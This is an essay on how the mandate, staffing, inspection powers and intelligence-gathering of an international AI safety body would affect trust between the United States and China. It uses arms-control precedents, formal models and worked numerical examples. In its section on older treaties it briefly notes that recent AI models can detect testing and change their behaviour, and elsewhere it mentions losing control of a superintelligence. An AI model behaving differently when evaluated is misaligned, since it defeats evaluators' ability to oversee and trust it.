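# How an International AI Safety Body's Mandate and Information-Gathering Affect Trust Among Rival States

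## What an international AI safety body is and why rivals might distrust it

An international AI safety body is an organisation that governments set up by agreement to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), set standards for it, or check what states and companies are doing with it. No such body yet has the power to inspect anything. The idea has backers in both China and the United States. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reprints a 2023 statement in which China's foreign ministry supported discussing an international institution within the United Nations. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an executive of the American company OpenAI raised the idea of a global body with China as a possible member.

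Washington and Beijing would each have to consider what they must let such a body see and who else might then see it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* surveys the offices that would handle AI talks in each capital. These include the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, on the American side, and the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army on the Chinese side. A document that an international body circulates to governments may therefore reach an intelligence service through routine distribution rather than theft.

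### The ladder of mandates

A body's mandate is what the law permits it to do, which may include studying, setting standards, collecting reports, inspecting, assigning blame or punishing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, may inspect nuclear facilities and report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot impose sanctions itself, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The mandates under discussion for AI range from a scientific panel, which requires almost no disclosure, to an inspectorate, which requires a great deal.

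A scientific panel reads research and writes assessments of it. It can work from published papers, public test results and whatever companies volunteer about how capability grows with computing power. States risk little by supplying this information. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from August 2026, argues that the leading firms in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-wide measures, so publishing them would hardly alter the balance between the two countries. That seems right for industry-wide figures, but less so the closer the figures come to one company's methods. Governments will certainly join discussions at this level. All 193 UN member states had a seat at the UN's first global dialogue on AI, in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

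An incident channel is a line one government uses to warn another, or a central office, of a serious AI accident or attack. A useful warning has to include which system failed, what it did, which safeguard failed and whether the danger continues. These details would also help an adversary learn what a rival's model can do and where the rival's laboratory is weak. American and Chinese officials discussed such a mechanism in September 2026. In mid-November it was not yet working, and warnings still depended on senior officials contacting each other directly, according to the Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

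Reports can also come before training begins. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firms that rent out computing power check for the notification before granting access. The resulting register would show who is training which models, and where.

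In shared model testing, governments can share either their test methods or the models themselves. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington and Beijing would try to share methods. For this, the body needs only test procedures, though even these can be sensitive, because anyone who reads a good test of whether a model helps with building a pathogen can learn what the testers know about pathogens. To test shared models, the body needs at least the ability to query an unreleased system, and at most its model weights, the numbers that constitute a trained AI system. An engineer who leaves a laboratory with the weights on a drive can run the model elsewhere without repeating the training.

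An inspectorate is a body whose staff may enter sites or examine systems to check whether states are keeping an agreement, as the IAEA's inspectors do at nuclear plants. For AI, the Scientific Advisory Board's brief suggests that inspectors might check how many AI chips a country uses, where the chips are, how much electricity they draw, what data went into training, and whether a system serves a particular purpose such as finance or war. Advocates acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with strict controls on AI development, lists this among its own drawbacks.

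This ordering is rough, because a frank report of a failure in a military system could reveal more than a visit by inspectors who only count chips.

### Staff, powers and intelligence

Verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a state is keeping its commitments, for instance by comparing the number of chips it declares with the electricity its data centres consume. It requires a commitment specific enough to check, such as "train no model above this size at this site" rather than "develop AI responsibly". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, therefore examines how broad goals can become concrete claims before comparing ways of checking them.

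Trust here means a state's estimate of the probability that a rival, or the body itself, will not exploit its cooperation. If China thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an inspector's notes will reach American intelligence, its trust in the body on that point is 80 per cent. Three design choices besides the mandate affect that estimate.

One is staffing. International civil servants answer only to the body. Seconded staff are experts whom a government lends to the body but still employs or pays. A chip specialist from an American national laboratory, for example, might spend two years with the inspectorate and then return to her old job. Some treaties have no common staff. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors watched an American one. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson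 Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari counted 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In the bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In the multilateral ones, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are difficult to coordinate, the three argue, and partly because states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

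The count shows who sends the inspectors but not who employed them last year or will employ them next year, which a suspicious government would want to know. This problem is worse for AI because of the gap in pay. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to the same source, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A body that cannot match such pay will be tempted to borrow people from governments or companies that can.

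Inspection powers determine where inspectors may go, how soon, and what they may look at. In a challenge inspection, one state requests a short-notice inspection of a site in another state where it suspects a violation. For example, Washington might notice heavy power lines running to an unlisted warehouse and ask for a team to enter it within days. Managed access rules let the inspected state cover equipment or limit what inspectors see, as long as they can still tell whether it is complying. The warehouse's owner might drape the racks and blank the screens but let the team count the chips and read the power meters.

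The last choice is whether the body should accept intelligence from its members. States watch one another with or without a treaty, using national technical means, which are their own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites and signal interception. Monitoring under the START treaties on strategic nuclear weapons relied chiefly on satellites, and each side agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring. All ten non-interference clauses that Andersson Sundén and colleagues found were in bilateral treaties, so there is little precedent for a body with many members who have promised to leave each other's satellites alone. Third-party intelligence is information about one member that another member's intelligence service gives to an international body, such as American satellite images of an undeclared Chinese data centre. If the body refuses such tips, it will mostly see the sites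 that states choose to list, but if it accepts them, it will depend on the few governments able to supply them, which are unlikely to be neutral.

### Three fears

The first fear is espionage by inspectors. It rests on the transparency-security tradeoff, the problem that monitoring thorough enough to expose cheating may also reveal secrets that endanger the inspected state. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the example of inspectors who visit a military base to look at nuclear weapons and also learn the base's weak points. They say the problem disappears if the method of checking reveals only compliance, or if the other side's intelligence services already know everything an inspector could pick up by accident. How severe the problem is for AI therefore depends on the method of checking and on how much rival intelligence services already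 know.

A state may also fear the political use of findings, even when the inspectors are scrupulous, because others decide how to act on their reports. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the IAEA loses legitimacy whenever its results enter political processes that the great powers dominate. The United States and China can both veto Security Council sanctions against themselves, so the danger for them is that allies, investors or export-control officials will act on a public finding. Beijing has related worries about which states are included. In November 2026, its foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings in AI when the United States and nine partners signed a supply-chain declaration, VOA reported.

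The remaining fear is the erosion of sovereignty. A government may object to an outside body having a say over its industry or armed forces, even if that body neither spies on it nor reports anything damaging. The Scientific Advisory Board expects some actors to see verification as overly intrusive governance of their domestic matters. At the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

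A measure that eases one of these fears may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Managed access protects secrets, but it cannot stop a majority of members from turning an ambiguous result into an accusation. Requiring consensus for findings guards against that, but it also lets the accused state block them. And limits on what inspectors can bring into a laboratory will not satisfy a government that objects to foreign authority over its laboratories.

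### What is particular to AI

The most valuable parts of an AI system are its code, data and weights, which are files that work just as well when copied. An inspector who has seen a centrifuge, by contrast, still needs a factory to build one. Harack and colleagues judge it extremely difficult for a state to show credibly that data has *not* been copied. Searching inspectors as they leave therefore cannot reassure a host state that they have taken nothing, and an international body that held weights for testing would have the same trouble proving that it had kept them safe. Most verification proposals start with chips because they are physical and countable, and because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

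Information about hardware can also be sensitive, however, because the same data centres can serve civilian and military work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of processors can train both medical models and cyberweapons. If armed forces come to regard chips as part of their strength, Harack and colleagues reason, they will not want a verifier to know where all the chips are. Export controls give China another reason to withhold this information. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China gave an international body a full inventory of its chips, it would also show Washington where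 those controls are failing. The agreement in that article's headline would be even harder to verify, because someone would have to look inside command systems to check that a human takes part in every major military decision.

Unlike nuclear weapons programmes, which belong to states, the leading AI systems belong mostly to companies, and governments often do not know what the companies know. Lee and Hedlin observe in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that the White House's September 2026 accord with leading companies does not require it either. Chinese authorities have wide powers over technology firms but divide oversight among several agencies. In the Slovenian version of the essay, printed in Delo as *Kako bosta velesili krotili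 umetno inteligenco*, Lee and Hedlin add that many of China's best technical experts work in private research institutes with no authority to demand a company's most advanced models, let alone its internal logs. Even in Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests unreleased models, access is at the companies' discretion, as Rost notes. A government could therefore sign a promise of openness in good faith but have no means of keeping it, and the companies would fear that a competitor might learn their methods.

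### The pretext problem

States with something to hide and states that fear spying both complain that inspectors are there to steal their secrets. In designing their verification schemes, Harack and colleagues assume a state that tries to demonstrate compliance while also looking for ways around the checks. To outsiders, that state's objections would sound the same as any other state's.

A state's complaint of espionage is weak evidence that it is cheating, as some invented figures show. Suppose other governments put the chance that it is cheating at 20 per cent, or odds of one to four. After the complaint, they should multiply those odds by the probability that a cheat would complain, divided by the probability that an honest state would. If both would always complain, the estimate stays at 20 per cent. If every cheat but only half of honest states would complain, it rises to 33 per cent.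 Observers can learn more from the state's response to an offer of managed access. If nine in ten honest states would accept but only three in ten cheats would, a refusal multiplies the original odds by seven and raises the estimate from 20 to about 64 per cent. This reasoning fails if an honest state believes that the covers on its equipment will not hold, because it will then refuse as well.

A government's fear of spying can also be sincere but mistaken, and a government that complains of spying to protect a weapons programme can happen to be right. Harack and colleagues attribute Saddam Hussein's continued obstruction of UN inspectors partly to concern that they would expose the apparatus that kept him in power, and that foreign states could then use this information to attack his regime. Whether inspectors did pass on such information, and what else he was hiding, cannot be settled by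 a claim about his motive and require separate evidence. Democracies can also object to verification. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information, and few would take that alone as a sign of a secret arsenal.

### What older treaties and other evidence can show

No AI inspectorate exists to study, so most arguments rely on nuclear and chemical precedents, which fit AI unevenly. Rost makes the main objection. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the thing they inspect, whereas a test of an AI model can show that a dangerous capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. Recent models can also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, largely because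 their proposals rely on controlling hardware and computations in data centres, which they think states could verify within a few years of serious effort. The two positions are compatible because the nuclear analogy works fairly well for chips and badly for what a trained model can do. How useful the analogy is therefore depends largely on which of these an agreement tries to limit.

AI also changes faster than chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put its development cycle at 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection procedures of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, mentions that the IAEA already inspects in the country's civil nuclear sector, so Beijing evidently does not object to foreign inspectors as such. But the non-proliferation treaty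 leaves the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers alone, so those inspectors never approach what China would most want to conceal. Harack and colleagues set out, without endorsing it, a pessimistic reading of the whole record, in which states have never significantly restrained a strategically important weapon for which they had no substitute.

Other kinds of evidence fill some of the gaps. Formal models show what follows if states weigh secrecy against the risk of being cheated, and when no level of inspection would suit both sides, but the results depend on the weights researchers choose. Case records show what governments did under real pressure, and archives sometimes reveal what they privately believed. Statistical studies can find patterns across many treaties, but they leave out agreements that failed in negotiation because of suspicion. Surveys cover officials and members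 of the public who have not yet faced the choice, and respondents bear no consequences for their answers. In trials of inspection methods, researchers can measure whether a technique provides the information inspectors need without revealing secrets. It is harder to test whether a rival's security service would believe the result, because the people running a trial usually trust one another already.

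## Formal models of monitoring, secrecy and trust

When two rivals build up their forces at the same pace, neither gains on the other and both end up poorer. Both would save money by agreeing not to build, but rivals seldom do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the transparency-security tradeoff, which leads states to refuse inspections. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other would cheat in secret, inadequate because a state that is not arming can prove it by letting its rival inspect. They use a model to work out when the tradeoff makes an agreement impossible.

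### Coe and Vaynman's model

State B can arm in secret, and state A wants to prevent this. The two bargain repeatedly over a disputed matter such as territory. In each round, A can offer B a share or end the game with a costly step such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it may still invest in weapons at a cost k, and the investment succeeds within the round with probability λ. If the investment fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B allows monitoring.

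The most important assumption is that openness can also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen B's. Inspectors might recruit informants, for example, or gather information on targets. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring produces no false alarms. They note that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, because A might punish B even though B had complied. False alarms could well be frequent with AI, since many things can explain an odd reading on a data centre's power meter.

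An agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that B expects to lose by cheating. Let S be the most that A can offer B for complying, which comes out of the costs of conflict and arming that the two sides avoid. Let G be the difference for B between having the new weapons and facing punishment. If δ is the weight that both states give to the next round compared with this one, B complies when

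δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the reward B would forfeit, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the finished weapons appear (λ) or because monitoring catches an unfinished attempt (τ(1 − λ)). The more B would gain from the weapons, and the faster it could build them, the higher τ has to be.

The security requirement sets an upper limit on monitoring. If inspections would reveal so much that A would do better to attack or out-arm B than to keep the agreement, B will foresee this and refuse them. Sometimes the least monitoring that would deter B from cheating is more than B can safely allow, so no agreement is possible even though both states would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both sides can arm, which is the case that matters for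 the United States and China.

In the model, if openness carried no military risk, the two states could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never need to be perfect. Fear of cheating therefore cannot fully explain why states fail to agree. The obstacle is that A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns about B. An international body could in principle solve this by monitoring B for A and reporting only whether B complies. But Coe and Vaynman say that A may doubt that the body would report cheating, and B may suspect that A has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

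"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its theory on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The interwar case is useful because the same governments, in the same years, agreed to limit some weapons and not others. The Washington and London naval treaties limited battleships without inspections. The ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and conscripts could fill out new divisions. France wanted inspections before it would limit these, and Britain refused.

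British records show why a state might resist inspection. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that France would then see that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth little. The Americans worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The British recorded their own fears in internal papers, so these were hardly a pretext meant for other governments, but Britain wanted to hide weakness rather than a violation.

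In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could watch from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to the negotiators' decision to drop inspections anywhere at any time and settle for narrower ones that protected other military secrets.

The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the tradeoff caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can usually also find a security objection to it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, first asks whether the adversaries are willing to negotiate at all, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model they are bargaining from the start.

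### A worked example

This illustration uses invented figures to show how the two limits move. It is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model. In particular, the host state only weighs what an agreement is worth against what it gives away.

Let m be the level of monitoring, which is also the probability of catching a state that cheats. A state that cheats gains 40 if it gets away with it and loses 60 if it is caught. Cheating does not pay if 40(1 − m) is no more than 60m, so m must be at least 0.4. The agreement is worth 30 to the host, but inspection exposes secrets, causing a loss of 50m. The host will accept monitoring if 50m is no more than 30, so m can be at most 0.6. Any level between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore deters cheating and is acceptable to the host. If the loss from exposure is 100m instead, the host will accept a level of at most 0.3, which is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement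 is possible.

A leak could double the exposure cost. Suppose the inspectors' notes would do 250m of damage if they reached the rival. If the host thinks there is a one-in-five chance of this, the expected cost is 50m. At two in five it is 100m. The break-even point is 30 per cent, so the host must believe there is at least a 70 per cent chance that the body will keep its secrets. Only the host's opinion of the body differs between these cases, while the rival's weapons and intentions stay the same.

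Seconded staff may raise the risk of leaks, but they may also detect more. If they double the exposure cost of each visit but detect one and a half times as much, the cost for a given level of detection is 100m divided by 1.5, or about 67m. That raises the host's limit to 0.45, which makes an agreement possible again. If they improved detection by less than a third, an agreement would still be impossible.

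Managed access works the other way round, because covers on equipment hide secrets but may also hide violations. If the exposure cost starts at 100m, covers that reduce exposure by 50 per cent and detection by 20 per cent would make an agreement possible. Covers that reduce exposure by only 25 per cent and detection by 30 per cent would leave the host worse off than having no covers, because inspectors would need so many more visits to reach the same level of detection.

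| Arrangement | Exposure cost | Least monitoring that deters cheating | Most the host accepts | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-five chance of a leak | 50m | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Two-in-five chance of a leak | 100m | 0.40 | 0.30 | No |
| Same leak risk, seconded experts detect 1.5 times as much | 67m | 0.40 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Same leak risk, good covers | 63m | 0.40 | 0.48 | Yes |
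| Same leak risk, poor covers | 107m | 0.40 | 0.28 | No |

The example assumes that secrets leak gradually as monitoring increases. This assumption fits model weights poorly, because a rival needs to copy them only once. If inspectors could reach the weights, the host would face a fixed risk from the first visit. If its loss from that risk exceeded 30, it would not accept even the lightest inspection. Keeping inspectors away from the weights entirely would help more than reducing the number of visits.

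### Technology with civilian and military uses

The technology being inspected partly determines how much a visit detects and how much it gives away. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* compares weapons on two properties. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a net for clearing debris from orbit looks a lot like a weapon for taking down satellites. Distinguishability also depends on whether the military and civilian versions share a production process, whether their owners deploy them in similar ways, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors must see more to be sure which one they are looking at.

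The other property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration increases how much each inspection reveals. Nuclear plants are separate from most other activities, so an inspector who visits one learns little about the rest of the country's forces. Drones are used much more widely, and an inspector who examines one kind may learn the weak points of others.

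Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to have the best prospects with technologies that are easy to distinguish and little integrated, such as long-range missiles since 1970. Aircraft and warships are easy to distinguish but highly integrated, and states have limited them by relying on their own intelligence or by restricting where inspectors go. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but little integrated, so states have tolerated intrusive inspection. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no danger beyond the civil nuclear programme, and they saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The worst case, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", is a technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, such as cyber weapons.

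Over time, satellites moved into the dead zone, where inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement would also reveal too much. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from military ones. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. By the late 1970s both armies and shipping companies used satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and Washington could not show that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might settle such questions but would disclose too much about American space systems.

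The full dataset covers 24 technologies in 29 episodes, because some technologies changed category. Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate, five as neutral and none as contrary. This is impressive, but they did the rating themselves, and some of the support is weak. For example, they count the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, but states had another good reason not to limit motor vehicles. As Coe and Vaynman observe, a ban would have deprived the civilian economy of them.

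The two papers, which share an author, give different reasons why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 but a similar negotiation succeeded in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. Soviet military missiles went into hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and flew from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Both explanations may be right. The second is more encouraging for AI, because governments could choose to keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings without waiting for better sensors.

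Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military systems will probably look just like civilian ones. That seems right for an agreement that permits civilian AI and bans military AI. It is less clear for a limit on the size of all training runs, because inspectors would have to measure how much computing took place but would not need to know its purpose. Integration would still be a problem, because the data centres they visited might also do military work.

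### Trust as a threshold

Coe and Vaynman point out that with good enough monitoring, rivals don't need to trust each other. When monitoring is imperfect, each state has to guess what kind of rival it faces. In articles published in 1997 and 2000, the political scientist Andrew Kydd formalized an older argument that states with nothing to fight over may still arm because each suspects the other of aggressive aims. The following example treats trust in that way, again with invented figures.

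Two states each decide whether to cooperate, for example by holding back from a dangerous project. If both cooperate, each gets 4. If neither does, each gets 0. A state that cooperates while its rival cheats gets −6, and one that cheats while its rival cooperates gets 2. A state with these payoffs prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, since 4 is more than 2, but it does not know whether its rival has the same preferences. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the rival is trustworthy and will cooperate. Cooperating yields 4p − 6(1 − p) on average and cheating yields 2p, so cooperating is at least as good when p is 0.75 or more. If two trustworthy states each estimate p at 0.6, both will cheat and each will get 0.

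An inspectorate could get them past the threshold. Suppose it reports "compliant" for 90 per cent of honest states and 30 per cent of cheats. A favourable report then raises p from 0.6 to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or 0.82, and the state cooperates. If the state thinks that the inspectorate clears 70 per cent of cheats, perhaps because the rival's own seconded staff sit on the inspection team, the same report raises p only to 0.66, and the state does not cooperate. A favourable report leads the state to cooperate only if it believes that the inspectorate clears no more than 45 per cent of cheats.

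Repeated reports can make up for distrust of the body only if their errors are independent. In that case, on these figures, a third favourable report would bring p to 0.76, just over the threshold. But if the body clears cheats because someone on its staff is protecting them, that person will probably do so every time, and the third report adds little to the first.

Monitoring can also lower the threshold for cooperation. Suppose that inspectors catch cheating early enough for the victim to respond, so that being exploited costs 2 instead of 6. The threshold then falls to p = 0.5, and the two states at p = 0.6 would cooperate without changing their opinions of each other. An incident channel or a register of training runs might help in this way even if neither side learns anything about the other's character.

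### Why states withhold intelligence

A verification body can find more violations if its members tell it where to look. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) argues that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and verification bodies but critical to effective verification. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) examine the risk to the agencies. A state that has caught another breaking the rules often wants to expose the violation, but doing so may reveal how it found out.

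In a draft chapter in *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson argue that disclosure brings both "incrimination benefits", such as international pressure on the violator, and "adaptation costs", because the violator can change its phones, move its equipment or arrest the informant. The informed state faces a dilemma only when both are substantial. If the violator is too poor to move its facility underground, for instance, the informed state loses little by disclosing what it knows. They argue that removing the sensitive details is a poor solution.

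Disclosing intelligence can do real harm, at least according to the American records that they quote. After the United States published its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the director of the CIA circulated an assessment that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. In the 1990s, Washington helped to set up and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but refused to give it intelligence linking top leaders to atrocities. States may also withhold information to protect companies' secrets. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada held back much of the information that might have cleared it. An AI company under suspicion might likewise prefer a bad report to opening its training records.

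Carnegie and Carson's remedy is a body that keeps secrets well. They compare it to a bank vault, whereas the usual view is that international organisations should spread information as widely as possible. The body would receive intelligence, analyse it and act on it, but few people would see it. For example, a government might value exposing a cheat at 20 and keeping its intelligence source at 100. It would then share the tip only if it thought the chance of losing the source was below one in five. A body that is careless with its files will therefore lose the cooperation of governments that share intelligence, as well as that of states that host inspections.

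To test this, Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows closely from the theory, but the fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to this change because many other things affect whether a country builds one.

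Secrecy also reduces trust, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge. The states with the best intelligence services decide which violations the body hears about, and they can withhold evidence against their allies. An accused state may never see the evidence against it. If the United States supplied most of the tips to an AI inspectorate, China could reasonably doubt that an accusation was fair, and would also notice how few accusations concerned American allies. Better confidentiality would encourage the United States to share more, but it would not reassure China that the accusations were fair.

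States may also withhold intelligence about violations for reasons other than protecting their sources. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. A government worried about this might withhold a tip even from a body that protected sources perfectly, if it expected the body to publish its findings.

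### Superintelligence and the size of the stakes

In the worked example, a host accepts more exposure if the agreement is worth more. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this idea to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks). They think an agreement not to build it would be so valuable that states would accept a fairly high risk of revealing secrets, and that control could succeed even if the tradeoff between transparency and security were not optimal.

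They begin with the case for an American race to superintelligence, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they argue, China or Russia would have reason to attack the American project before it finished. A system that could defeat armies would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and if they kept control, they could use it to overpower their own democracy. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if it expected the other to do so. This makes it a trust problem, like the example with the threshold of 0.75.

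The arithmetic supports them up to a point. With an exposure cost of 100m, an agreement worth 30 failed, but one worth 40 would just succeed, and for one worth 100 the host would accept complete transparency. However, the exposure cost may rise with the stakes. If superintelligence decides wars, the main training cluster is the most valuable target in the country, and anyone who steals an advanced model's weights has taken much of the advantage. If the agreement's worth rises tenfold from 30 to 300, but the exposure cost also rises tenfold to 1,000m, the host's limit is still 0.3.

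Katzke and Futerman also claim that verification could be "far from perfect", because the wider the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will cooperate. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for restraint and 1 each for racing. As printed, the payoffs for one-sided defection make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does, which contradicts their description. If those two payoffs are swapped, a state should cooperate when it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one in nine. This low threshold assumes that holding back while the rival races is scarcely worse than both racing (0 instead of 1). Advocates of racing think it is far worse, and a payoff of −71 would raise the threshold to 90 per cent.

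Another of their examples leads to the same figure. Suppose the United States is 90 per cent sure that it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it regards losing control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, it will race, because racing carries a 10 per cent risk and holding back a 20 per cent one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would do the same. A favourable report from the inspectorate that clears 30 per cent of cheats would be enough, raising American confidence from 80 to 92 per cent, but one from the inspectorate that clears 70 per cent would raise it only to 84 per cent. If the United States were 95 per cent sure of controlling its own system, neither report would be enough. Imperfect verification can therefore work, but how imperfect it can be depends on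 how dangerous each government thinks its own project is.

Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be fairly easy. They argue that a superintelligence project would be, in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, distinguishable, because it would need the very largest data centres, and unintegrated, because the economy cannot depend on something that does not yet exist. Satellites could detect the construction without revealing anything new. States could also keep training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI.

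This is optimistic, because inspectors would be visiting data centres and laboratories that already exist and do plenty of other work. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what is being trained there. American officials had the same difficulty with nuclear plants in 1967. According to Vaynman and Volpe, one of them advised that outside observation could often locate a facility but that finding out what went on inside usually took an inspection. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

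Another problem is that these models assume governments already agree about the danger. They even suggest that showing each other they are rational might be enough for the two sides to establish trust. But a rational government that was confident it could control a superintelligence might prefer to build one while its rival held back. The rival would know this and would have to guess how confident that government was.

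## Washington and Moscow: inspection refused as espionage, then accepted, then suspended

Between 1946 and 2023, Washington and Moscow considered many proposals for inspecting each other's weapons. They refused some as espionage, accepted others, and later gave up some that had worked. Because the rivals stayed the same while the proposals varied, the record helps test the models' prediction that whether a state accepts inspection depends on how much inspectors would see. The test is rough, since leaders, arsenals and satellites changed too.

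### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up if all countries placed their nuclear industries under an International Atomic Development Authority. According to his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, license and inspect all other nuclear activity, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to recruit people of proven competence, from many countries where possible.

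He expected ownership to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other dangerous plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. But the Authority's staff would also have more reasons to travel, because they would continuously survey the world's uranium and thorium and watch for secret mining. Foreign geologists would have to cross the Soviet Union, a country about which Western governments knew little.

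Baruch also wanted to abolish the veto for atomic violations, because the UN Charter let Moscow block any Security Council penalty against itself. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. Delegates privately called the idea "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, doubt that the veto was worth fighting over, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

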